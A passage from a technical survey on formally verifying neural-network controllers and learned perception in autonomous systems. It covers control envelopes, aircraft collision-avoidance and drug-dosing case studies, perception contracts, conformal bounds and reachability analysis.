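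VerSAILLE then uses a network verifier to check whether the invariant contains any state in which the network's output makes the monitor formula false. If a sound verifier finds no such state exists, the network only takes actions that the envelope allows, so the envelope's proof applies to the network. Each allowed action taken from a state in the invariant leaves the car in the invariant at the next decision, where the same reasoning applies. The guarantee therefore has no time limit, even though the verifier only checked single decisions.

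To make this rigorous, Teuber and colleagues define a program in differential dynamic logic that behaves exactly like the network. They prove that if the verifier finds no violation, the safety theorem still holds when this program replaces the envelope. In the notation of the split, ψ is the statement that the network's output satisfies the monitor formula throughout the invariant. The verifier can check this without modeling the car's motion, and the proof in KeYmaera X doesn't involve the network's weights.

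### Curved constraints and false alarms

The resulting query is easy to check for a very simple system. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) describes an imaginary car that can set its velocity v instantly and must keep its position p positive. The network only has to satisfy p + Tv > 0 whenever p > 0, and most modern verifiers can check this because it is linear. Real cars can't change velocity instantly, and their braking distance grows with the square of their speed. The cruise-control query therefore contains squares and products of variables, and combines many conditions with "and" and "or". Standard verifiers accept only linear constraints in a fixed logical arrangement.

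Teuber and colleagues built a procedure called Mosaic to bridge this gap. It surrounds each curved constraint with straight-line approximations that a linear verifier can use. It also divides the network's input space into regions and gathers all the unsafe outputs for a region into one query, so that the verifier doesn't analyse the same region repeatedly. For one aircraft network, Mosaic reduced about 39 trillion logically possible combinations of constraints to about 19,000 queries.

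The approximations can make a safe output look unsafe, so Mosaic checks each apparent violation against the original constraints. This is possible because the network uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, the whole network computes a single linear function. Every apparent violation lies in a region where this holds, so a solver for nonlinear arithmetic can test that function against the constraints. For networks made of linear pieces, Mosaic reports a violation if and only if one exists, though the worst-case running time is still exponential in the number of ReLU units.

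A violation occurs when the network takes an action outside the envelope. It does not always lead to a crash, because the envelope may be stricter than necessary.

Teuber and colleagues tried the method on a cruise-control network with 256 ReLU units. The verifier took 87 seconds to find the network unsafe, and about 3% of the network's inputs led to unsafe actions. They then retrained it, starting more of the training runs in the regions where it had failed. After two rounds, the verifier took 124 seconds to certify the network everywhere except at gaps below 0.08, where the car would need a backup controller that brakes. None of the six general-purpose solvers they tried could settle the same question for either version of the network within 12 hours.

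### Collision warnings for aircraft

Teuber and colleagues ran a harder test on networks that advise pilots how to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The networks came from earlier research on ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. There is a separate network for each previous advisory, and each network has 270 ReLU units in six layers of 45. These were the largest networks they verified. They took the control envelope from an earlier proof by Jeannin and others, which assumes that the aircraft responds to an advisory with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter or a third of gravity, depending on the advisory.

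The analysis covered intruders in level flight, with height differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second and 6 to 40 seconds until a near collision. It ignored the advisory that there is no conflict. Two of the eight networks were safe.

| Previous advisory | Result | Total time (hours) | Counterexample regions | Time to first counterexample (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
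| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | none | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | none | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
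| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

In one counterexample, the system tells a pilot to climb and then to descend, and a near collision follows six seconds later. Mosaic needed its exact check to prove the "do not climb" network safe, because the approximations alone produced false alarms.

The two positive results are narrow. When the intruder was also climbing or descending, a partial search found counterexamples for both networks that had passed. A pilot may also receive several advisories in a row, so two safe networks don't make the system safe if it can switch to the others.

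### Networks that pass tests and fail proofs

Prebet and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to highway driving in a single lane, where the other car can accelerate and brake freely. This makes the envelope more complicated than in the earlier cruise-control example. KeYmaera X completed all the proofs about the envelope in about three minutes of computing time, but the networks did much worse.

The first network chose between braking, keeping its speed and accelerating. The verifier found 14,917 counterexample regions in 3.6 hours. Prebet and colleagues started simulations from these regions and found 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop. In a separate test with emergency stops, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, although every run started from a state where a crash was avoidable. The cars in its training simulator had rarely braked hard,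 so it had never learned to allow for this.

For the second attempt, cars in the simulator had a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop at each control step. The new network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking car in front, but those runs had missed the dangerous states. The verifier still found 11,059 counterexample regions, and simulations from those regions produced thousands of crashes. A network for steering an airship had failed in a similar way after 30,000 simulated steps without a crash.

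The study also exposed problems in the simulator. Its default "brake" action lowered a target speed, so a car travelling well below its target could accelerate when the network selected "brake". In some simulations, the car crashed even though it was braking as the proof required, but these crashes disappeared with smaller time steps. Prebet and colleagues treated the written specification as correct in each case, but they acknowledge that the model could be wrong instead of the simulator, which a proof about the network can't determine.

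### A proof about drug doses

The second case study by Daggitt and colleagues concerns a medical device that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic. The case study is relevant to robotics because the device makes decisions at intervals while the physical process continues between them. The network's five inputs are the drug's concentration in the patient's body and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units and one output, the dose.

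A dose D raises the concentration gradually as the body absorbs it, and the concentration then falls as the body eliminates it. In a standard model with blood volume V, absorption rate kₐ and elimination rate kₑ, the concentration after time t is

C(D, t) = (D/V) × kₐ/(kₐ − kₑ) × (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

The concentration from a new dose peaks at t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ). The property ψ requires that, for every permitted input, the current concentration plus this peak not exceed a safe limit. With kₐ = 3.5 and kₑ = 4.5, the values in the paper's sample command, the peak is about 32% of D/V. If the limit were 20 and the current concentration 12, the network could output any dose for which D/V is at most about 24.8.

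The proof that ψ is enough to keep the concentration safe uses induction over the doses. It assumes the device waits at least t* between doses, so the concentration from earlier doses is no longer rising when a new one arrives. From then on, the earlier doses contribute no more than they did when the device made its decision, and the new dose never contributes more than its peak. ψ limits the sum of these two amounts, so the concentration stays between zero and the safe limit at every moment, for any number of doses.

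This argument takes about 1,200 lines of Rocq and uses existing libraries for derivatives, limits and exponentials. The proof needs them because numbers like t* are usually irrational, and Marabou can't work with irrational numbers directly. Vehicle therefore gives Marabou rational bounds, and the Rocq proof shows that they are correct. Daggitt and colleagues knew of no earlier proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a continuous system with a neural controller is safe for unlimited time.

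The theorem is about overdoses and does not establish that the treatment works. A network that always chose a dose of zero would satisfy ψ. The model also treats the whole body as a single volume, and any error in that simplification carries over to the proof.

### What the proof takes on trust

Rocq checks the 1,200 lines but not the network, which Vehicle gives it as a function with unknown contents, plus an axiom stating that this function satisfies ψ. The axiom is justified only if Marabou's answer is correct and Vehicle has translated ψ into the same statement for Marabou and Rocq. Neither Marabou nor Vehicle supplies a certificate that Rocq could check. Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the network file so that the Agda and Rocq versions can detect whether someone has replaced the network since it was verified.

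Daggitt and colleagues argue that this arrangement is currently the only practical one, because earlier attempts to represent trained networks inside theorem provers had trouble scaling. They consider a mistranslation unlikely because Vehicle is a deliberately small language. VerSAILLE had a larger gap because it combined the results from KeYmaera X and the network verifier by an argument on paper.

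Verifiers that produce checkable proofs could remove much of this trust. Imandra already has a proof checker that can import proofs from Marabou, although Vehicle doesn't use it yet. *TorchLean* (2026) instead uses the theorem prover Lean to check a neural controller and a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that should decrease as the system moves. Outside software proposes both, and Lean certifies that the required inequalities hold by checking bounds on the network's behaviour over regions of inputs. If an error in the outside software produces a bad candidate, Lean will not certify it.

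### Rounding errors

The VerSAILLE proofs also assume that the network computes with exact real numbers. Computer chips round their results, and Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, show that this can invalidate a correct proof. They describe a robot at distance p from a wall that can choose any speed v towards the wall, provided that Tv ≤ p, where T is the length of a control cycle. With exact arithmetic, the robot never hits the wall. But a robot at the wall must choose a speed of exactly zero, and any positive error will cause a collision. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because the robot can't reverse and small errors over many cycles can use up any margin. The solution is to let the robot move backwards so it can correct for errors.

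The cruise-control envelope had a similar flaw. If the gap is barely larger than the braking distance, the car must brake at almost exactly its maximum rate. At a closing speed of 40 and a gap of 8.01, braking at 100 requires a distance of 8, but braking at 99 requires about 8.08.

To find such flaws, Teuber and colleagues treat safety as a game. One player chooses actions from the envelope, and the other chooses the errors and anything about the surroundings that the envelope's model leaves unspecified. An envelope is robust if the first player can always keep the system safe. The cruise-control envelope failed this test, so they revised it and proved the new version both safe and robust. They then verified the network again, allowing an error of up to 1.0 in its chosen acceleration. Verification time increased from about 2 minutes to 9.

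The proofs for the two safe aircraft networks were also repeated with rounding errors included. These networks choose from a list of advisories, so a tiny rounding error can change the choice when two options have nearly equal scores. The proof then has to show that either choice would be safe. Both networks passed, in 27 and 19 minutes, compared with 19 and 16 minutes without rounding errors. A tool called Daisy then generated code for each network with a guaranteed limit on its rounding error. For the aircraft networks, this required numbers of up to 42 bits. The same method can include bounded errors from sensors and motors, but someone has to establish those bounds first.

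### Known envelopes and small networks

VerSAILLE requires a control envelope that someone has already proved safe. Researchers have produced envelopes for cars and aircraft, and Kabra and others have automated part of this work, but Mitsch still lists extracting an envelope from a trained network as an open challenge. For the inspection drone's approach to a wall, the cruise-control envelope would be a reasonable starting point, since both problems depend on braking distance. It would not cover wind gusts or the forces on the probe after contact, which would require a new envelope and safety proof.

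The networks are also small. Later work has extended the method to more complicated traffic, rounding errors and continuous-time proofs in Rocq, but not to much larger networks. The finite-precision study used networks of 256 and 270 ReLU units, and the drug-dosing network has 192. Prebet and colleagues reduced their second highway network to 32 units because the time to verify a network and list its counterexamples grows exponentially with its size. Other verifiers can handle networks with hundreds of thousands of units, but only over tiny parts of the input space, such as small changes to a single image, whereas an unlimited-time proof has to cover every state in the invariant.

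Safe networks can be hard to obtain, even at this size. Teuber and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the main obstacle to further case studies was the shortage of networks that remain safe for unlimited time.

These networks all take a few physical quantities as input, such as a distance and a speed. The safety proof uses the same quantities, so a monitor formula can serve directly as the network's contract. The inspection drone's camera network takes an image as input, so it has no such ready-made contract.

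## What can be promised about learned perception, and do probabilities compose?

The inspection drone's camera network still lacks a usable contract, because no formula defines which arrays of pixels show a wall two metres away. *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Hsieh, 2023) illustrates the scale of the problem. Many standard vision networks take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each image contains 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10^362,000 possible images. Almost all of them look like static. No simple boundary separates the images that show a wall from the rest, because the same wall produces very different pixels in sunshine, in shade and after rain.

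Hsieh avoids the problem by treating the camera and the network as a single component that takes the true state of the machine as input and outputs an estimate of it. The contract can then specify how close the estimate must be to the true state without mentioning pixels. Light and weather appear as the conditions under which the estimate must be accurate.

### Perception contracts

Researchers call the resulting statement a perception contract. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function M that gives, for each true state x, a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. It must meet two conditions:

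- Conformance: in every state x of a given region, and in every permitted lighting or weather condition, the actual estimate is in M(x).
- Correctness: the whole system is safe with any component that always returns an estimate in M(x).

This is the split that Daggitt and colleagues use for networks with simpler inputs, and it involves the same trade-off between the two conditions.

A small invented example shows how a controller's proof uses the bound. Suppose the drone should stop 20 centimetres from a wall. At each step, it estimates its distance, subtracts 20 and moves forward by half of the result. If the true distance is d and the estimate is at most e too large, the drone's new distance is at least

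d − 0.5(d + e − 20) = 0.5d + 10 − 0.5e.

If d is at least 20 − e, the new distance is also at least 20 − e. So a drone that starts farther away than this never gets closer than 15 centimetres if e is 5, but it could hit the wall if e is more than 20. The bound on the error can also vary with the state. For example, an error of up to 10% of the true distance could be 50 centimetres at a distance of 5 metres, but the drone would still stay about 18 centimetres away because the error shrinks as it approaches the wall.

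The region in the conformance condition must include every state the system reaches, which seems to assume part of what the proof should establish. Li and colleagues note that a very rough over-approximation of these states is enough, and that the contract can then be used to prove a much stronger conclusion.

### Landing an aircraft by camera

Li and colleagues tested the method on a prototype landing system. A simulated aircraft starts 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres. The real perception software finds reference points on the runway in each image and calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. To be safe, the aircraft must stay inside a series of shrinking boxes that lead to the runway.

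The contract came from data. Li and colleagues sampled states and lighting conditions, fitted a typical estimate for each state, and then fitted a radius around it that was large enough to include a chosen share of the samples. Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the sample can be. If a fraction p̂ of n independent samples conform, then with confidence 1 − δ the true fraction p satisfies

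p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

They wanted a true conformance of 90%, a margin of 1 percentage point and 99.9% confidence. This requires about 34,500 samples, and they used 40,000. (Strictly, the inequality applies to samples that played no part in fitting the contract, but the published algorithm uses the same samples for both.)

Their algorithm then computed the reachable set of an aircraft that could receive any estimate in M(x). Whenever this set extended outside the boxes, the algorithm divided the starting states into smaller groups and discarded some lighting conditions. After 12 rounds, the reachable set fitted inside the boxes, and 92.4% of the samples conformed to the contract. The discarded conditions included very dim light, very bright light, and a patch of nearly normal light with the sun at an angle that made the runway too bright for the software to find its reference points.

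All 30 simulated landings in the remaining conditions were safe, while 8 of 10 in the discarded conditions were unsafe. The safety theorem does not explain why the 30 landings were safe, because it requires every estimate to conform. About 410 of the 30,000 estimates in those landings did not, an average of 14 per landing, and one aircraft left the computed reachable set.

The gap is wider in Li and colleagues' other case study, a drone that flies through a series of gates in a photorealistic simulator. They aimed for only 70% conformance because the drone's perception was very sensitive to fog and darkness. All 20 test flights in the approved conditions succeeded, and 19 of 20 in other conditions failed. The method was very good at finding dangerous conditions, even though its proof relied on a premise that the data contradicted.

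In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) synthesized contracts that also fitted images recorded while the systems were running. Li, Ji and colleagues replaced the invariant in the correctness condition with a Lyapunov function, so the contract can also establish stability.

A running robot cannot look up M(x), because it doesn't know its true state. But it can use the contract in reverse, as *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) proposes, to find out how wrong an estimate might be. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) apply this idea to cruise control in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*. Their system finds the set of states that could have produced the current estimate and acts on the riskiest one. It prevented safety violations in 33 of 45 simulated scenarios where the original system had failed,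 and increased completion times by 2.8% on average. Miao and colleagues learned the reversed contract from data, and they attribute the other 12 failures to imperfect conformance, meaning that the true state was sometimes outside the computed set.

### Replacing the camera with a table

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, point out that a probability of conformance does not translate into a probability that the whole system is safe. They calculate the second probability directly for TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. They replace the camera and the network with a table of how often the network gives each answer, based on 11,108 images. This is the part of the table for the aircraft's heading:

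| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The table and simple models of the controller and the aircraft together form a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its current state and chance. The program PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far within a given number of steps. This calculation takes less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps, regardless of the network's size.

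The percentages are only estimates, though. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the final result, but the software could not compute them beyond four steps in two hours. The intervals left out errors that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never placed an aircraft on the right when it was far to the left, but with only 398 such images, the true rate of this error could be as high as 0.75% at 95% confidence.

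The Markov chain also treats each new image as independent of the previous ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong, and 17.9% of the images failed it. In their model, the aircraft stops after ten failures in a row. If the failures were independent, this would happen in about three of every 100 million sequences of ten images, but in fog it might happen in every sequence.

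Suppose a network is wrong 1% of the time in bright light and 19% of the time in the dark, and half of all runs take place in the dark. If the light stays the same throughout a run, the chance of three errors in a row is about 0.69% in the dark and 0.34% overall. Calculating it from the average error rate of 10% would give only 0.1%. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) therefore uses separate tables for bright and dark conditions, analyses a 20-step scenario for each, and combines the results.

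### Conformal prediction

Another approach is to count whole runs instead of images. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) do this in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. They use conformal prediction, which turns a list of past errors into a bound on the next one.

Suppose engineers fly a drone 99 times, record the largest distance error in each flight, and choose the 95th smallest of these errors as their bound. If the next flight is like the others, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has at least a 95% chance of being within the bound. In general, for N flights and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the error with rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A bound that holds with 99.9% probability requires at least 999 flights.

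This works for any network and any distribution of errors, but the flights must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution. Independent flights under the same conditions are exchangeable, but successive images from one flight are not, because glare that spoils one image will probably spoil the next. Each flight therefore contributes only one number. The 95% is an average over possible sets of calibration flights. If the flights are independent, about one in ten sets of 99 flights would give a bound that holds for less than 92% of later flights.

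Geng and colleagues tighten the bounds by dividing the state space into regions, since perception is often worse in some places than in others. Each region has its own bound and its own share of the permitted failure probability. They tested this on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, with a network that estimates its position from blurred images. With seven regions, the bounds held in 95.2% of 2,000 test runs. The reachable sets were about 21% smaller in total than those from the best competing method, which used a separate bound for each time step, but verification took 256 hours instead of 48. The blur did not break exchangeability because the calibration images were blurred too.

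Changing the controller can invalidate a bound on perception error, because the controller determines which images the camera captures. Suppose a drone's distance error is 2 centimetres plus half a centimetre for each degree of tilt. With a controller that never tilts the drone by more than 4 degrees, the error is at most 4 centimetres. The engineers rely on that bound when they install a new controller that brakes harder to keep a 4-centimetre margin from the wall. If braking tilts the drone by 10 degrees, the error rises to 7 centimetres and the bound no longer holds. Geng and colleagues avoid this problem by collecting all their runs with the controller that they verify. If engineers change the controller, they need new calibration runs, and any safety filter that intervenes in flight must be active during those runs.

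### Adding up the risks

Under a stochastic contract, if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds with at least a stated probability. Such contracts can be combined with the union bound: the probability of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate failure probabilities, even if the failures are not independent.

If a drone has four parts and each works correctly in 99.9% of runs, all four work in at least 99.6% of runs, because their failure rates add up to at most 0.4%. Over 1,000 runs, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 400% on the probability of a failure, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%. If the true failure rate were 0.4% and the runs were independent, the chance of completing all 1,000 without a failure would be about 1.8%. To promise a 99.6% chance of completing all 1,000 without a failure, the engineers would need each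 part to fail in no more than one run in a million.

It therefore matters what a percentage refers to. A camera network that makes ten estimates per second makes 12,000 in a 20-minute flight. If 99.9% of its estimates are accurate, it still makes 12 inaccurate ones per flight on average.

The percentages must also apply to the inputs that each part receives in the assembled machine. Suppose a planner fails in 10% of narrow passages and never fails elsewhere. If narrow passages make up 1% of its tests, its measured failure rate is 0.1%. But if another part leads the drone into a narrow passage on half of its flights, the planner will fail on 5% of flights. A worst-case contract does not have this problem, because it covers every permitted input, however rare or common.

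Very low failure rates are also extremely expensive to demonstrate. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, a test without failures must be long enough to make this probability 5%, so

T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ.

For a rate of one failure in a billion hours, this means about three billion hours without a failure. Ten thousand drones flying day and night would need 34 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

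Hsieh cites an estimate that self-driving cars would have to travel 8.8 billion miles to show that they match human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The formula above gives only about 275 million miles because it assumes a test without any deaths. At the human rate, 8.8 billion miles would include about 96 deaths, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%.

Testing the parts separately makes the problem worse. If four parts together must fail less than once in a billion hours, the union bound requires each part to fail less than once in four billion hours, and showing this by testing takes 12 billion failure-free hours per part. Composition helps only if most parts have worst-case proofs, which leaves the whole failure budget for the few that do not.

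### What a mixed chain proves

Geng and colleagues prove a theorem for such mixed chains. The statistical part shows that the perception error stays within its bound throughout a run with probability at least 1 − α. The worst-case part shows that if the error does so, the state stays within the computed reachable sets. The state therefore stays within those sets with probability at least 1 − α. The worst-case part adds no risk, and it covers every pattern of errors within the bound, including long series of errors in the same direction.

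The conclusion is still statistical. Suppose the inspection drone has worst-case proofs for its planner and flight controller, and its camera has an error bound that holds in 95% of flights. If the wind and the wall stay within their assumed limits, the engineers can claim that the drone stays safe with at least 95% probability on a flight that is exchangeable with the calibration flights. If those flights covered all kinds of weather, the 95% claim does not apply to foggy days alone. It also guarantees nothing about flights where the camera's error exceeds its bound, although many of them may be safe too, as in the landing simulations.

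In some settings, engineers can replace the statistical part with a worst-case one. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) do this for flat objects of known shape, such as stop signs and runway markings, whose images can be described by a formula. Their model represents a stop sign as eight polygons, projects the corners onto the camera's sensor and works out which pixels each polygon fills. They use this model to train a network to estimate the camera's position and orientation, with a guaranteed limit on the error.

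The guarantee requires a calibrated camera, a fully visible object and a black-and-white image that differs from the ideal one by no more than a set amount. Camera positions that produce the same image must also be close together. A drone could meet some of these conditions if someone painted a marker on the wall, but dirt or shadows on the marker could still make the image differ from the ideal one by more than the permitted amount.

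### Contracts for foundation models

Some robots now use foundation models, large models trained on broad collections of text, images or other data. The October 2026 agenda by Zheng and colleagues proposes contracts for these models too, but as specifications that guarantee nothing by themselves. For example, a contract for a model that identifies pedestrians would state the conditions in which the model's answers should be reliable, how it expresses uncertainty, how long each answer remains valid and when it must output "unknown".

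Zheng and colleagues propose converting the model's output into an explicit description of the scene, such as a list of objects and their positions, that conventional software can check. This makes the later reasoning easier to verify, but an error in the conversion can undermine it. If the description leaves out a pedestrian, the robot can hit that person even if its planner follows every rule. The contract for the conversion therefore has to cover how well the description matches the physical world, which often only testing can establish.

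The agenda lists reasoning with contracts under probabilistic perception and tracking uncertainty from one component to the next as open problems. Zheng and colleagues also warn against merging proofs, test results and statistical estimates into a single confidence score, because these depend on different assumptions. They cite error bounds like those of Geng and colleagues as an example of what a contract could contain, but they do not prove such a contract for a foundation model. They describe full verification of general-purpose models as technically remote. Frequent model updates add a practical difficulty, because each new version needs new calibration runs before a conformal bound applies to it.

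## How far does reachability analysis get with a neural network in the loop?

The theorem by Geng and colleagues needs a computed reachable set as well as a bound on the perception error. Forward reachability analysis produces such sets by following all the permitted states at once. It starts from a set of states and repeats three steps for each control period:

1. Enclose every output that the network could give for a state in the current set.
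2. Enclose every motion of the plant under those outputs until the network acts again.
3. Take the enclosure at the end of the period as the new current set.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, prove by induction that this kind of procedure is sound. The first set contains all the starting states. If the set at one step contains every state the system can reach by then, an enclosure of everything that can follow from it contains every state reachable by the next step. The tool reports that the system is safe if no enclosure contains an unsafe state, and "unknown" otherwise.

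### Intervals and lost dependencies

The simplest enclosure is a box, which gives each variable an interval. Take a cart at position x on a track. Every half second, a tiny network sets the cart's velocity to

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x).

This equals −x for every x, so the cart halves its distance from the centre in each period. A cart that starts within 1 metre of the centre is within 1 millimetre of it after ten periods.

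Interval arithmetic, by contrast, bounds each ReLU output between 0 and 1 when x is between −1 and 1, so u is between −1 and 1. The new position, x + 0.5u, is then between −1.5 and 1.5. The interval grows by half every period and extends 58 metres to each side after ten periods. Each step is sound, but the calculation treats x and u as unrelated, so it includes a cart on the far right that keeps driving right. Manganaris and colleagues note that early tools for closed loops often had large over-approximation errors.

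### Bound propagation and splitting

Bound propagation preserves part of the relationship between x and u by bounding each unit with straight lines instead of constants. If a ReLU's input z is between −a and a, then

0.5z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.5a.

Substituting these lines into the cart's network gives

−x − 0.5a ≤ u ≤ −x + 0.5a.

The new position is therefore within 0.25a of 0.5x, and so within 0.75a of the centre. The computed set now shrinks by a quarter each period, and after ten periods it extends less than 6 centimetres to each side.

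In a larger network, software combines such lines through all the layers to get linear upper and lower bounds on each output in terms of the inputs. It can set the slope of each lower line anywhere from 0 to 1 to tighten the result. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe this technique as the basis of the leading network verifiers, which run it in parallel on graphics processors. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* applies it to the network and one time step of the plant in a single calculation.

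Splitting the set at x = 0 removes the remaining error in the cart example. Within each half, neither ReLU unit switches, so the network is linear and calculating the halves separately gives the exact answer. Branch-and-bound software automates this by dividing the problem wherever the bounds are too loose and checking each piece. The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of variables, since halving the range of each of 12 variables produces 4,096 pieces.

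Akinwande and colleagues' tool, CLIPPER, can divide the set at later times as well as at the start. With 96 pieces in each case, this made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller on two test problems than dividing only the starting set did. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines forward and backward analysis to reduce the work.

### Zonotopes

Boxes also can't rotate with the set they enclose. When a square rotates by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the square. If the motion rotates the set by 45 degrees at every step and the tool draws a new box each time, the box's width grows by a factor of √2 per step. After ten steps, it is 32 times the original width, even though the true set hasn't grown. Control engineers call this the wrapping effect.

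A zonotope avoids it. It is the set of all points

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + βₘgₘ,

where c is the centre, the vectors g are called generators, and each factor β can be anything from −1 to 1. A square has two generators, one along each axis. To rotate the square, a program rotates the generators, and the result is exact. Zonotopes also preserve dependencies, because two variables can share a factor. For the cart, x = aβ₁ and u = −aβ₁ + 0.5aβ₂, so β₁ partly cancels when the program adds x and 0.5u.

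Each approximation adds new generators, so tools regularly have to merge some of them, which loosens the set. A zonotope also has flat sides and is always convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Polynomial zonotopes allow products and powers of the factors, so they can describe curved, non-convex sets.

In tests on vehicles that turn, CORA, a tool based on polynomial zonotopes, did better than CLIPPER. Akinwande and colleagues think this is because CLIPPER reports its reachable sets as boxes. CORA verified a unicycle model in 13 seconds, compared with 79 for CLIPPER.

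### Taylor models

Most plants are nonlinear, so the tool also has to enclose curved functions. A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and an interval that is certain to contain the error. For angles between −0.5 and 0.5 radians,

sin θ = θ − θ³/6, with an error of at most 0.0003.

For angles between −2 and 2, the error bound is about 0.27, roughly a thousand times larger. A wide set therefore causes larger errors, which widen the next set further.

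*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) explains how the tool JuliaReach bounds the solutions of a differential equation. The tool first approximates the solution with a polynomial in time and in the deviation from a central starting state. It then guesses an error interval and substitutes the polynomial plus the interval into the integral form of the equation. If the result lies within the polynomial plus the interval, so does the true solution. If not, the tool widens the interval or shortens the time step and tries again.

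Higher-degree polynomials do not always help. Xie and Alanwar use the function 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1, whose Taylor series around zero converges only when x is within 0.2 of zero. An enclosure based on the degree-10 Taylor polynomial is about 30 million times wider than the true range. An enclosure based on a degree-10 Chebyshev polynomial, which is fitted to the whole interval instead of its centre, is 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

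The same problem affects the smooth switches that some controllers use to blend two modes. If τ measures how gradual the switch is and m is the distance from the set's center to the switching point, the Taylor series converges only for sets that extend less than √(m² + π²τ²) to each side. With τ = 0.05, this limit falls to 0.16 at the switching point. Chebyshev polynomials have no such limit, although wider sets need higher degrees.

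### Guards and resets

Jumps take a lot of computation because the states in a set don't all reach a guard at the same time. Suppose the bouncing ball starts anywhere between 9.9 and 10.1 metres. The lowest ball lands after 1.421 seconds and the highest after 1.435. Between these times, the reachable set has two parts, with some balls falling at about 14 metres per second and others already rising at about 7. Any convex set that contains both parts also contains a state where the ball is motionless near the floor, which is impossible in the model at that time.

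When many small sets cross the guard, the tool usually either starts a separate analysis from each one or encloses them all in one convex set, which adds error (*Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes*, 2024). If each set split into ten at every bounce and the tool never merged them, there would be 100,000 sets after five bounces. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) calls the intersection with guards the main difficulty in analysing hybrid systems.

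In a case reported by Geretti and colleagues, a spacecraft approaches a space station and may abort at any moment between 120 and 150 minutes. The tool Ariadne could not finish the analysis because it had no way to recombine the huge number of trajectories this produced. By merging the crossings into common sets, CORA finished in 37 seconds and JuliaReach in 61. In another problem, the path passes so close to a circular guard that trajectories from some starting states cross it twice and others four times, so the number of jumps is also uncertain.

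A guard can also be useful. On a pair of coupled oscillators, CORA's users added two artificial guards across the path, without which the computed set would have exploded in size. The guards helped because recording the states as they cross a surface removes their spread along the direction of travel.

Some newer set representations store the separate parts together. *Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) adds factors that can only be −1 or 1, so a single formula can describe several disconnected pieces. This representation can describe the reachable sets of certain discrete-time hybrid systems exactly. However, Xie, Zhang and Alanwar say in *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (2025) that existing representations either become loose when the dynamics are strongly nonlinear or grow exponentially after jumps. They propose combining hybrid and polynomial zonotopes to address both problems.

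### Limits from theory

No tool can decide reachability for all hybrid automata. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) established the boundary between decidable and undecidable classes, and gave an algorithm for initialized rectangular automata. In these, each variable's rate of change stays within fixed limits that don't depend on the other variables, and the variable is reset whenever those limits change. Even the bouncing ball is outside this class, because its height changes at a rate equal to its velocity, which is another variable.

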